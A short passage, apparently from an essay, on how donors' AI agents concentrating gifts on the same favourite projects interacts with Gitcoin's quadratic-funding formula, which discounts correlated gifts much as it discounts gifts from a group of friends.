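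Donors could avoid much of this by telling their agents what they care about, or by having them spread gifts over several causes instead of backing only the favourite. Gitcoin's newer formula also offers partial protection. It discounts gifts from a group of friends, and it would similarly discount gifts from a thousand agents that always supported the same projects, even if the agents were right to support them.
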